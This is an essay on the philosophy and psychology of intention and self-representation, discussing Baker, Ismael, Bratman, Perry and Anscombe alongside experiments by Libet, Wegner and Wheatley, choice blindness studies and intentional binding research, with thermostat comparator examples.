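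Baker's later work contains a better reply, which Berkich quotes. A dog wants a bone, the bone is buried over there, and so it digs there. The dog is automatically at the centre of its world, and its own paws will do any digging that results from its reasoning, so it needs no concept of itself to represent whose digging it is. By then Baker distinguished this "rudimentary" first-person perspective, which infants and many animals have, from a "robust" one that only persons have. She thought the rudimentary kind was enough for a minimal form of agency. Even in 1981 she allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense. Berkich notes that she doesn't explain how a child gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one.

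Berkich objects to premise 3 because he thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares the machines she has in mind to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on notches somebody cut in a disk. Other machines pick up information from sensors, learn by trial and error, evolve through random changes to their code, or write programs of their own. For example, mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the terrain and chose their own routes. He considers this intention-forming "of the crudest sort".

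This shows that a machine isn't limited to what its programmer tells it. But Baker could say that a rover's sensors only give it more third-person information, the kind that failed to help Oedipus, and Berkich grants that nobody knows how to program a robust first-person perspective. A stronger objection to Baker's argument is that it applies equally to people. If no rules lead from third-person information to a first-person perspective, people must have got theirs some other way, perhaps from how their bodies and brains develop. Baker gives no reason why a machine couldn't get one from how it is built.

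### Steering by a map of oneself

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, thinks that steering by a map, as the rovers did, distinguishes systems that really have goals from systems that only seem to. A termite colony builds elaborate structures and stores food for the winter, but no termite has a plan for the colony, and nothing in the colony combines the information the termites gather. Each termite responds to its immediate surroundings. Ismael calls this self-organisation.

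Her main example of the alternative, self-governance, is a ship with its crew. The sailors take sightings and read instruments to plot the ship's position on a map. The officers compare this position with the destination and choose a direction, and the crew set the sails and rudder to match. The ship's movement changes the next readings, and the cycle starts again. Ismael calls this cycle a "self-representational loop". Nobody on board needs a view of the whole, because the map brings the information together.

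Self-governing systems are more flexible than self-organising ones. In a self-organising system, the response depends on the stimulus in a way that is fixed or changes only slowly, through conditioning. In a self-governing system, the response also depends on where the system represents itself as being and where it is trying to go. In a west wind, for example, a ship needs one setting of the sails if the harbour is to the north and another if it is to the south. Ismael argues that conditioning is too slow for anything that moves around freely, because its position changes faster than its habits can. Self-governing systems can also carry out long and complicated plans.

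Ismael uses this contrast against Dennett, who draws no line between real and merely apparent goals. She thinks talk of beliefs and goals is literally true of self-governing systems, because a process of comparing positions with goals really takes place inside them. Dennett has emphasised that the brain has no central office where a captain sits. Ismael answers that a system can deliberate even if each of its parts is blind to the whole.

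Her argument is convincing about navigation, but flexibility can have other sources. A hungry animal approaches food that it would have ignored an hour earlier, and hunger doesn't require a map showing the animal's position. A second problem is that Ismael counts missiles that navigate by GPS as self-governing, so a missile with a map would literally have goals, while a target-seeking torpedo might not. Many people would say that neither intends anything. Ismael partly anticipates this objection, since she calls self-governance "at best a precursor" to the kind of intentionality people have, which she connects with language, culture and sometimes consciousness.

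Even if Ismael is right about where the line falls, her line is different from the one in the necessity claim. The ship's map shows where the ship is and where it is going, but not that the ship wants to get there. Ismael regards thinking about one's own thoughts as a further ability that can be built on self-governance, so on her account a system can have goals before it represents any of its own mental states.

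### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's planning theory, from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), is the leading account on which intending doesn't require representing oneself. He argues that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. If someone merely wants to play basketball this afternoon, that desire competes with their other desires when the time comes. Once they *intend* to play, the matter is settled unless something gives them a reason to reconsider. They start working out how to get to the court and rule out plans that clash with the game. As Ally puts it, people need plans to coordinate their own activities over time and to coordinate with each other.

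None of this requires a planner to represent her own intentions. A calendar program can reject a booking that clashes with another by comparing their times, without representing anybody's intention to attend. A person's plans could constrain each other in the same way. Calendar programs don't have intentions, but on Bratman's theory that is because they don't settle what to do and then find ways of doing it, not because they don't represent intentions.

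Self-representation is more useful when people reconsider plans or make them together. Someone who asks herself whether to stick to her decision is thinking about the decision, and two people carrying a sofa have to tell each other which way they mean to turn. *Conscious Intentions* treats aligning intentions in this way as central to joint action, and speculates that conscious control became established because it helped people to cooperate. Bratman later added to his theory policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons for acting. These are higher-order states, but like Frankfurt he uses them to explain self-government, not intention as such.

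### Comparing the theories

The table lists what each theory requires an agent to represent and what, on that theory, the representation is needed for. The last column gives each theory's consequence for the necessity claim about intention in the ordinary sense.

| Author | What the agent represents | What it is needed for | Does the necessity claim follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman and Searle | The intention itself, as the cause of the action | Every intention | Yes, though Searle's reply to his critics leaves little for the agent to represent |
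| Anscombe | What she is doing | Intentional action, at least by agents who can say what they are doing | Not if animals have intentions without this knowledge |
| Velleman | Her future action, and her own expectation of it | Every intention | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Which of her desires she wants to act on | Being a person and having free will | No |
| Baker, in 1981 | Herself, in the first person, as the one who will act | Full agency | Only a related claim, about representing oneself |
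| Ismael | Her position in relation to her goal | Having goals in a literal sense | No |
| Bratman | Future actions and ways of carrying them out | Planning | No |

Harman, Searle and Velleman hold that intending requires self-representation because they put self-representation into the content of every intention. The problems that led them to do so have other solutions, since guidance explains the climber case and Bratman's theory explains how an intention can settle what someone will do. Baker's argument is different because it depends on who is represented. "I shall go home" is about the thinker and an action, and someone could think it without thinking about her own desires or intentions.

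## What it takes to recognise oneself doing something

The proposal about self-representation requires more than Baker's first-person thought, because the system has to recognise itself as doing what it does. That could mean several things. In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man working a hand pump that sends water to the tank of a house. He might have any of these thoughts:

1. The pump handle is going up and down.
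2. This body is moving the handle.
3. I am pumping.
4. I am pumping in order to fill the tank.

Each thought includes more than the one before and takes more evidence to establish. If the man reacts when the handle stops, he has registered its movement. To find out whether he also registers what is moving it, we could attach a motor that drives the handle and carries his arm along. The handle moves as before, so if he responds differently, he can distinguish this body moving the handle from the handle moving this body.

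He could do the same for a stranger by watching the yard on a screen. To test for "I am pumping", we need a case in which he has accurate information about his own body but doesn't realise the body is his, so that we can see what changes when he finds out.

Evidence that he represents his purpose is easy to confuse with evidence that he has one. If he stops when the tank is full, that shows only that his pumping is goal-directed, as a thermostat's heating is. To show that he also represents his purpose, he would have to use information about it in some further way. For example, he might say beforehand that he will stop if heavy rain fills the tank, or turn down a rowing machine from a neighbour who thinks he is pumping for exercise.

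If the sufficiency claim is to explain where intentions come from, the purpose he recognises can't already be an intention, because recognising it is supposed to turn it into one. So "in order to fill the tank" has to describe a goal of the kind that even a thermostat has.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, but he never caught up with anybody. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his trolley.

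Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he lacked the belief he would express as "I am making a mess". No other way of referring to him seems able to replace the "I" and still explain why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", and a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the shop" requires a similar additional belief.

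Pointing doesn't help either. If the shopper sees himself in a mirror and takes the reflection for somebody else, as the man with the rucksack did, he can truly say "He is making a mess", but he will still speed up to catch the culprit. We needed this kind of test for the man at the pump. The shopper has accurate information about his own body throughout, but he looks in his own trolley only when he thinks of that body as himself.

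Philosophers call words like "I" and "now" indexicals. What they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Perry also imagines a professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon. At noon he is still in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Perry explains these cases by distinguishing what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and can be expected to check their own trolley, although each believes something about a different person. Other people can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in that state.

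Some philosophers think this makes too much of the word "I". Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that an agent can generally act without taking account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. "I" refers to whoever says it, but the shopper's way of thinking of himself always refers to him, so it might work more like a private name, provided it is connected to the body he can move.

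Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes their view that the whole topic is "an illusion", and calls Perry's answer to them devastating. They are suspicious partly because ordinary names produce similar puzzles. Someone who longs to meet Mark Twain may ignore Samuel Clemens, though no indexical is involved. But the belief that Clemens is Twain would solve that puzzle, and it contains no "I", whereas every belief that would solve the shopper's seems to contain one. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are, in the sense he originally meant. Whoever is right, the shopper gained a way of thinking about himself that he didn't have while chasing the man in the mirror.

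People can also fail to recognise themselves as having done something they did on purpose. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) retells Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. The soldier could later read about the hero and admire him without thinking "I did that".

The sugar example also shows that recognising oneself doing something isn't enough for intention. The shopper correctly thinks "I am making a mess", but he hasn't been making it on purpose. The spilling isn't even goal-directed, since nothing about it would change to keep the sugar flowing if the flow stopped. The sufficiency claim avoids this counterexample only because it requires a system to represent its goals, not just its effects.

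### Mistakes about who is acting

If thinking "I am pumping" meant finding someone who is pumping and concluding that he is oneself, it would always be possible to pick the wrong person. *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (Coliva and Palmira, 2024) begins with someone who sees crossed legs in a mirror and judges "My legs are crossed", when the legs are Fred's. If he instead makes the same judgement because of how his legs feel, he may still be wrong, since his calf may only be brushing against his knee, but he hasn't mistaken anybody else for himself.

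Sydney Shoemaker gave this difference a name in 1968. A statement that *a* is F is open to "error through misidentification" if a speaker could know that some particular thing is F and wrongly say that *a* is F only because he mistakes that thing for *a*. A judgement is immune when this can't happen. Immunity depends on how someone arrives at the judgement, so the same words can express an immune judgement on one occasion and not on another.

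Gareth Evans explained immunity by the absence of an identification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* presents his test, a thought that *a* is F depends on an identification if we can see it as the result of knowing that *b* is F and that *a* = *b*. The man at the mirror relies on "those legs are crossed" and "those legs are mine", and the second is false. When he goes by feeling, he makes no such identification.

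It is less clear whether "I am pumping" is immune. Wittgenstein distinguished uses of "I" that require us to recognise a particular person from uses that don't, and *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* notes that he put "I am trying to lift my arm" among the latter. (Wiseman denies that Wittgenstein held the immunity thesis that others have found in this passage.) But a man can try to pump while his arm stays still, and then "I am pumping" is false. His mistake is about what is happening, not about who is doing it.

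Suppose a surgeon crosses the nerves of two neighbours, so that one feels what happens in the other's arm. He thinks "I am pumping" while his own arm hangs at his side and his neighbour pumps, so he seems to be mistaken about who is acting. In *Action and immunity to error through misidentification* (2012), Lucy O'Brien considers such cases and examines an argument for immunity that assumes bodily feeling is neutral between moving one's arm and having it moved. If so, the crossed nerves tell the man that an arm is going up and down, but not that anybody is pumping, so there is no agent for him to misidentify. The argument depends on that assumption, and O'Brien also asks whether cases that don't rely on bodily feeling would be a greater threat to immunity.

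Nobody's nerves are crossed in this way, so in practice these judgements are safe. Philosophers call this de facto immunity. A judgement with logical immunity would be safe in any possible circumstance. Coliva and Palmira think the best candidates for logical immunity are judgements about one's own mental states, because anyone who felt another person's pain from the inside would be in pain herself. Others disagree, because some patients with schizophrenia report having thoughts that aren't their own. If the argument about pain also works for trying, "I am trying to pump" is logically immune, though "I am pumping" may have only de facto immunity.

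With immunity, some of a system's information could only be about itself, so the system doesn't need to pick itself out to use it. Evans thought first-person thought also requires being able to accept facts about oneself that one learns the way one could learn facts about anyone, such as a date of birth read in one's documents. The shopper does this when he connects the trail of sugar with himself. Suppose a thermostat in the hall receives the message "the thermostat in the hall has a stuck switch". If it can't connect the message with the information from its own sensors, it fails Evans's test, however good those sensors are.

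### Pumping and poisoning

In one version of Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water into the tank of a house, unaware that somebody has poisoned the water. He moves his arm up and down, and by doing so he works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. Anscombe counts these as four descriptions of one action. The man knows that he is doing it under the first three descriptions but not under the fourth. He is also making the pump click and casting a shadow on a rockery, but these descriptions have little to do with his purpose.

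In another version, the man supplying the water knows it is poisoned but doesn't care, because he only wants his pay. Anscombe says that he still doesn't intentionally supply the house with poisoned water. Many people would find this too lenient, but the case still illustrates the difference between knowing that one is doing something and aiming to do it.

Whether a system recognises what it is doing therefore depends on how the action is described. If it had to recognise its action under every true description, nobody would pass, and if any true description were enough, the man could pass by noticing the clicks. The description must connect the action with the goal. Device C, the thermostat that checks whether its heating works, has a memory cell that records "heating", but it has no record that it is keeping the room near 20 degrees, so its description of the action leaves out the goal.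 Device D does better because its table includes the target.

### Subtracting one's own effects

Before a system can recognise its actions at all, it needs some way to distinguish what it brings about from what merely happens around it. One mechanism for this is a comparator, which subtracts the predicted effects of the system's own action from what its senses register. It works in four steps:

1. A controller sends a command, for example to a heater or a muscle.
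2. A copy of the command goes to a predictor.
3. The predictor uses a model of the room or the body to calculate what the senses should register if the command takes effect.
4. The comparator subtracts this prediction from what the senses do register.

Device C has a simple comparator. Suppose the room is at 18.0 degrees when C switches its heater on. The copy of the command reaches the predictor, which calculates that ten minutes of heating should raise the temperature by 0.5 degrees. Ten minutes later, the thermometer reads 18.9, a rise of 0.9.

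observed rise − predicted rise = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

C attributes 0.5 degrees to its own heating and the remaining 0.4 to something else, such as sunlight or an oven. If C hadn't switched the heater on and the room had warmed by the same amount, the predicted rise would have been zero, and C would have attributed the whole 0.9 to something else.

The result depends on the predictor's model. If somebody has fitted a more powerful heater that warms the room by 0.9 degrees in ten minutes, C will attribute nearly half of its own effect to something else. If the heater is broken and the sun happens to warm the room by exactly 0.5 degrees, C will attribute the sun's effect to itself. People make both kinds of mistake. Haggard points out that someone can feel she has done something she hasn't, or do something and not feel responsible for the outcome.

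An early version of this idea comes from Hermann von Helmholtz, who wanted to explain why the world seems to stay still when we move our eyes, although its image slides across the retina. As Haggard describes the theory, the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict the image's movement, and cancels that movement before we become aware of it. If you close one eye and press gently on the lid of the other, the scene appears to shift, because your finger has moved the eye without the usual command and the brain has no prediction to subtract.

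A comparator can also explain why people can't tickle themselves. When a woman strokes her own palm, her brain uses a copy of the command to her moving hand to predict the touch. Suppose the touch has a strength of 10 and her brain predicts 8. Subtracting the prediction leaves 2, so she feels the touch but it doesn't tickle. When a friend strokes her palm in the same way, her brain has no command to copy, so the full 10 remains.

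A person can watch a friend's finger coming and still squirm, so expectation alone doesn't explain why her own touch doesn't tickle. The prediction that prevents the tickle must be more exact than ordinary expectation or come from a different source. A copy of her own motor command would meet either requirement. Experimenters can test this more directly by altering the relation between a movement and the touch it produces.

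### What subtraction leaves out

The comparator sorts changes into those the system's commands explain and those they don't, but it doesn't reveal what the commands are for. Haggard gives the example of someone who opens a window to cool down. Suppose she makes the same movement the next day to call to a friend, knowing that it will also cool the room. Her brain can make the same predictions on both days about the feel of the window frame and the colder air. If the predictions are correct, the subtraction leaves nothing on either day, even though cooling the room was her goal on one day and a side effect on the other. The man at the pump would likewise feel the same resistance in the handle whether he meant to supply the household with water or to poison it.

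A thermostat does contain a number about its goal, the error *e*, but that number comes from comparing the room's temperature with the target, not with a prediction. A device could calculate both the error and the comparator's result without representing that it was heating *in order to* reduce the error.

The comparator also leaves out "I". If a landlord wired a monitor in his office to receive copies of C's commands and thermometer readings, the monitor could do the same subtraction and get 0.4, but it wouldn't be recognising its own effects. We say that C distinguishes "self-caused" changes because we know whose commands it is using, but the calculation doesn't include that fact.

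One could reply that C doesn't need to include it, because C can copy only its own commands. François Recanati's theory of bodily experience would support this reply. On his view, as Coliva and Palmira explain it, the feeling that one's legs are crossed has a content with no subject, something like *legs crossed*, and the way the information arrives determines whose legs they are. Similarly, the comparator's result might mean only *commanded* or *not commanded*, and the wiring would determine whose command it was.

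That is probably enough to prevent tickling, but it isn't enough when another agent is involved. Suppose a second thermostat was also heating the room and caused the extra 0.4 degrees. C's comparator would treat this heat exactly like sunlight. To represent that the other thermostat caused it, C would have to represent itself as one of two thermostats, which subtraction doesn't require.

The comparator also suggests an answer to O'Brien's question about crossed nerves. If the surgeon gave one neighbour a copy of the other's motor commands as well as the feelings from the other's arm, the predictions would match the feelings. The first man might then be aware of pumping, and not merely of an arm going up and down, although his neighbour was the one pumping. So if our awareness of acting comes entirely from a comparator, its immunity to error through misidentification is only de facto. A defender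 of logical immunity would have to say that we are aware of our own trying in some other way.

### Conditions for full recognition

Someone can have the right kind of thought about an action that isn't happening. In *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, Mylopoulos quotes an exchange with a patient who was completely paralysed on her left side. Asked to raise both arms, she raised the right one and said that she had raised the left one too. Her claim was in the first person and described the action she had been asked to perform, but it didn't depend on what her left arm was doing. A true claim can also fail to depend on the action it describes. A machine that prints "I am heating" all day is right whenever the heater is on, but it isn't recognising anything.

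Recognition can also be accurate without affecting the action, as with the man who could predict his sneezes. Ismael points out that the loop through which we use a model of ourselves to guide our movements doesn't regulate the heartbeat. A runner can feel her heart racing and know that it is supplying her muscles with oxygen, but changing her mind about what it is doing wouldn't slow it.

A system therefore fully recognises itself as doing X in order to bring about Y only if it meets all of the following conditions.

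| Condition | What would show that a system meets it | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| First-person content | Learning about the body that is doing X leads the system to change its own behaviour, without having to discover whose body it is | The shopper chasing his reflection |
| The right description | It represents the action as X, and not only under some other true description | The man at the pump, if X is poisoning the household |
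| The purpose | It can use the information that X is for Y, besides pursuing Y | Velleman's walker on Fifth Avenue, who has forgotten why he is there |
| Dependence on the actual state | If the action or its goal were different, the system would represent it differently | The patient who said she had raised her paralysed arm |
| A role in control | If the system represented the action or its goal differently, it would act differently | The runner and her heartbeat |

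Of the five thermostats, Device E, which consults a table to lower its own target when fuel is short, comes closest to recognising itself doing something. The table lists E's target and whether E is heating, updates when either changes, and affects what E does next. E may not meet the condition of first-person content, because it has no way to use a message about "the thermostat in the hall".

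## Experiments on healthy people's awareness of their own actions

Someone drawing a line can guide her hand accurately and still be wrong about where it went. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked volunteers to trace lines straight ahead on a tablet while a mirror hid their hand and showed them a line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted this line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. When the line tilted right, the hand had to veer left to make it look straight, and the volunteers consistently made this correction. Afterwards, the researchers asked which way the hand had gone. The volunteers grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and although four got the direction right, nine did not. They did no better in a second session, when they closed their eyes and drew the direction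 in which they thought the hand had moved.

The veering was goal-directed, since a different tilt would have produced a different correction. So purposeful control of a movement doesn't require an accurate conscious representation of that movement. But this doesn't refute the necessity claim, because all the volunteers knew they were trying to draw a straight line. Like Anscombe's man at the pump, they knew what they were doing under some descriptions but not others.

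### Errors that people register but don't report

People can represent a movement without reporting it. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick while in a brain scanner. On 79 per cent of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path, by about 20 degrees on average. After each movement, participants said whether the path had deviated and rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5. They noticed 67 per cent of the deviations, but they brought the cursor to the target whether they noticed or not.

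When participants missed a deviation, they tended to be less confident the further the cursor had strayed. The researchers measured this by dividing meta-*d*′, which reflects how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, by *d*′, which reflects how well their answers separate deviated trials from normal ones. A ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the answers. The ratio was 0.99 when people said they had noticed a deviation and 0.96 when they said they hadn't.

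Pereira and colleagues take this to challenge the idea that people monitor their actions poorly. The two results may be compatible, though, because participants answered different questions in the two tasks. A person can sense that something went wrong without being able to say where their hand went. These participants were also looking out for deviations and were cautious about reporting them, so they may have partly noticed some of the ones they missed. But the cursor's largest error would by itself have allowed them to detect only 42 per cent of the deviations, so they must also have used information from somewhere other than the screen, perhaps from the hand or from the command to move it.

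In other tasks, people judge even the movement itself well. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) cites two studies of a partly virtual game of skittles in which players accurately represented the speed of their throw and the angle of their hand at release. How much people know about their movements therefore seems to depend on what the task requires them to know. Their feeling of control may depend on this too. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) tested the comparator account of this feeling against the view that people feel in control when they see their goal achieved. The experiments favoured the second account, even when people's movements differed quite widely from what the task required. That would explain why a volunteer whose line looks straight has no reason to think about her hand.

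### Timing the urge to move

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tried to find out when people become aware of intending a movement. They compared this moment with the start of the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement.

The main results come from five students. Each watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, waited for at least one full turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds, so an urge 200 milliseconds before the movement was nearly five marks earlier. The researchers averaged the brain recordings over each series of 40 movements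 because they couldn't get a meaningful reading from just one. In other series, the students reported when they became aware of actually moving, or of a faint pulse delivered to the hand at unpredictable times.

| Event | Average time in relation to the start of muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning ahead | 1,025 ms before |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms before |
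| Reported awareness of wanting to move | 204 ms before |
| Reported awareness of moving | 86 ms before |
| Reported awareness of the pulse | 47 ms before the pulse itself |

In most of the series without planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. The last two rows show that reports made with the clock can be wrong, since people can't feel a pulse before it arrives. If the students misjudged their urges in the same way as the pulse, the urges came about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which makes the gap wider. Students who had already timed their movements in a session also placed their urges about 50 milliseconds earlier than those who timed the urges first. None of these errors is large enough to remove a gap of 350 milliseconds, although in five series with a later readiness potential the gap was only 87 milliseconds on one of the two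 measures.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. If an intention begins when the readiness potential does, people have intentions for about a third of a second before they are conscious of them. That would count against the idea that every intention is conscious, but not against the necessity claim, which allows for unconscious representation. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) explains that Libet thought people could still veto an act once they became aware of the urge. A veto would be a clear case of someone using a representation of her own intention to control what she does, but brain activity might precede the decision to veto as well.

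### Drifting up to a threshold

The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger has questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision at all. On his account, activity in the relevant parts of the brain drifts up and down, and a movement starts when it happens to reach a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, its change over a short time is

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × time + noise

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *kx* is a leak that grows as the activity grows. Suppose that *I* is 1 and *k* is 2. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.5, because the push and the leak cancel out there. If the threshold is 0.7, the person moves only when noise carries the activity the rest of the way.

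If we line up 40 recordings at the moment the activity crossed the threshold and average them at each earlier moment, the average rises smoothly towards the movement, because every recording ends at 0.7 and most were around 0.5 a few seconds earlier. The activity was only drifting towards the threshold when this rise began, though the average looks like a plan building up. If this is right, the commitment to move comes when the activity reaches the threshold, which is much closer than the start of the rise to when people say they became aware of wanting to move.

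A recent experiment supports part of this account. *Probing for intentions* (2025) interrupted people with probes and asked whether they were aware of preparing to move. Contrary to earlier findings, the build-up of the readiness potential before a probe wasn't related to whether people reported preparing. According to the paper's computer model, the best explanation is that people have some access to the drifting activity and can consult it when a task requires them to. The paper concludes that the readiness potential doesn't mark the beginning of a conscious intention.

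Instructions to look for an urge may help create the experience of one. Some of Libet's students said they felt themselves "watching for" the wish to move when they had to time it, but not when they had to time the movement. The instruction doesn't seem to have altered the readiness potential, which was similar in both kinds of series.

A less famous result from the same experiment may matter more for the necessity claim. Three of the five students each had a series in which some movements surprised them, because they had moved without first being aware of any urge. These look like voluntary acts without a conscious intention to perform them at that moment. However, the students could have had an urge and forgotten it, and they had all agreed beforehand to make such movements.

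### Who stopped the cursor?

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley think that people infer that they willed an action, much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. In their view, people feel they willed an action if a matching thought came shortly before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), they tested how much timing matters, using a set-up inspired by the Ouija board.

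Each of 51 students worked with a partner. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 objects, such as a swan and a dinosaur. About every 30 seconds, they heard music through headphones and stopped the cursor. The student also heard words, some of which named objects in the picture. After each stop, the student marked a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

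The partner was secretly working for the researchers. On four trials, the partner heard instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, and the student heard the object's name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. On average, students rated these forced stops at 52. They gave higher ratings when they heard the word 5 or 1 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The words don't seem to have influenced where the cursor went, because on trials where the partner left the stopping to the student, the cursor ended up no closer to an object when the student had just heard its name.

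This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A rating of 52 is close to the middle of the scale, and students gave an average of only 56 to the stops the partner left to them, so they weren't confident about those either. Because the partner couldn't always force the right stop, each of the four timings had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and just eight students gave usable ratings for all four. The students were also helping to move the board and expecting to stop during the music. A student who was about to stop when the cursor came to rest on the swan might reasonably have thought that she had contributed.

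Later studies have extended the idea to cases where the person contributes nothing to the outcome. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the researchers had first led them to think ill of the victim. People watching a player shoot baskets were also more likely to think they had influenced the player's success if they had pictured it beforehand. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments in which people felt some control over another person's arm movements after hearing or seeing cues that matched the movements. These studies make the main result of the cursor study more believable, although they don't repeat it exactly.

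People also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. In experiments by Wegner and Valerie Fuller, a student placed her fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, and a partner's fingers rested on top of hers. The student heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and tried to answer for the partner by sensing tiny movements in the partner's fingers. The partner heard no questions, but the students gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time and credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence. Patients with delusions of control make a more serious version of this mistake.

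The key-pressing result is more interesting for the necessity claim, since the students produced correct answers without fully recognising that they were the source. But they knew they were pressing the keys and were trying to pass on somebody else's answer, so it is doubtful that they were answering the questions on purpose. The cursor study concerns the sense of agency instead, and suggests that people can think they intended something when no such intention guided what happened.

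Wegner and Wheatley go much further, saying it is an error to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions, because unconscious processes produce both. Their experiment can't establish this. If a fuel gauge sometimes sticks at "full", we should be careful about trusting it, but we can't conclude that the needle never depends on the petrol. To show that thoughts about an action don't affect it, the researchers would need to vary the thoughts in cases where the person really does act. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* adds that inference after the event can't easily explain some aspects of the sense of agency, such as why people's own touch feels weaker to them than someone else's.

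### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found that people can be wrong even about a choice they made moments earlier. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) describes the method, which Johansson and his colleagues published in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive face from photographs of two women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so participants had to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

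Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people readily explained the choice they hadn't made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018) reports that these explanations didn't differ significantly from explanations of real choices in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. If people had direct access to their reasons, we would expect the two kinds of explanation to differ somewhat. Perhaps people explain even their real choices partly by trying to work out what a sensible person would have liked about the face.

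The measured rate of choice blindness depends on when participants are asked about the swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) describes an experiment with 87 adolescents. Only about 10 per cent pointed out the swap at the time, but more than half said later that they had noticed something. Some may have been too polite to mention it, and others may have realised only when the question suggested it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) helps decide between these explanations because it measured participants' pupil size as well as their behaviour. Many participants who hadn't reported a swap showed signs of having detected it.

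This makes the effect less dramatic but doesn't remove it. Someone who notices the swap without saying so and still praises the wrong face is giving reasons that didn't lead to her choice. Choice blindness undermines the assumption that a sincere-sounding explanation reveals an earlier intention. It doesn't show that the choice happened without self-representation, because the participant may have been fully aware of preferring the face she chose and then remembered it poorly.

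### Actions and effects that seem closer together

A measure of intention that didn't depend on people's reports about their intentions would be useful here. In 2002, Haggard and his colleagues seemed to have found one, an effect called intentional binding. *Decoding time from space* (2026) explains how researchers usually measure it. A participant watches a rotating pointer like Libet's, presses a key and hears a tone about 250 milliseconds later. She then reports when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. In separate baseline trials, she reports the time of a keypress without a tone or a tone without a keypress.

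Suppose her baseline reports are accurate, but when the key produces the tone, she places the keypress 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 40 milliseconds too early. The interval would then seem to last 190 milliseconds instead of 250, a binding effect of 60 milliseconds. Haggard found that an action and its effect seem closer together when the action is voluntary, but not when the movement is externally caused. If that always held, binding would distinguish voluntary actions from other movements even when people couldn't say what they had intended.

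Researchers now disagree about how binding relates to the sense of agency. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) notes that many studies treat intentional action as necessary for binding, while more recent work suggests that binding reflects the experience of agency only indirectly. One alternative explanation is that people perceive any cause and its predictable effect as closer together in time than they are, and that a person's own keypress is just a very familiar cause.

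In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), people acted alone, with another person or with a computer. Binding was much the same in each case, which the researchers take as evidence that it mainly reflects how predictable the outcome is. Yet in the human pairs, people who took the lead reported a stronger sense of agency and showed stronger binding. This pattern did not appear with the computer, which dominated the task and left people little room to lead. So binding may depend on how much influence people have over an outcome as well as on how well they can predict it, and neither is the same as intending the outcome.

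*The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) goes further and says that treating binding as a measure of an implicit sense of agency is a misinterpretation. It also criticises studies that compare people's estimates only with the actual interval. Someone who estimates a 250-millisecond interval at 190 milliseconds may be bad at judging short intervals, and only a suitable baseline can rule that out.

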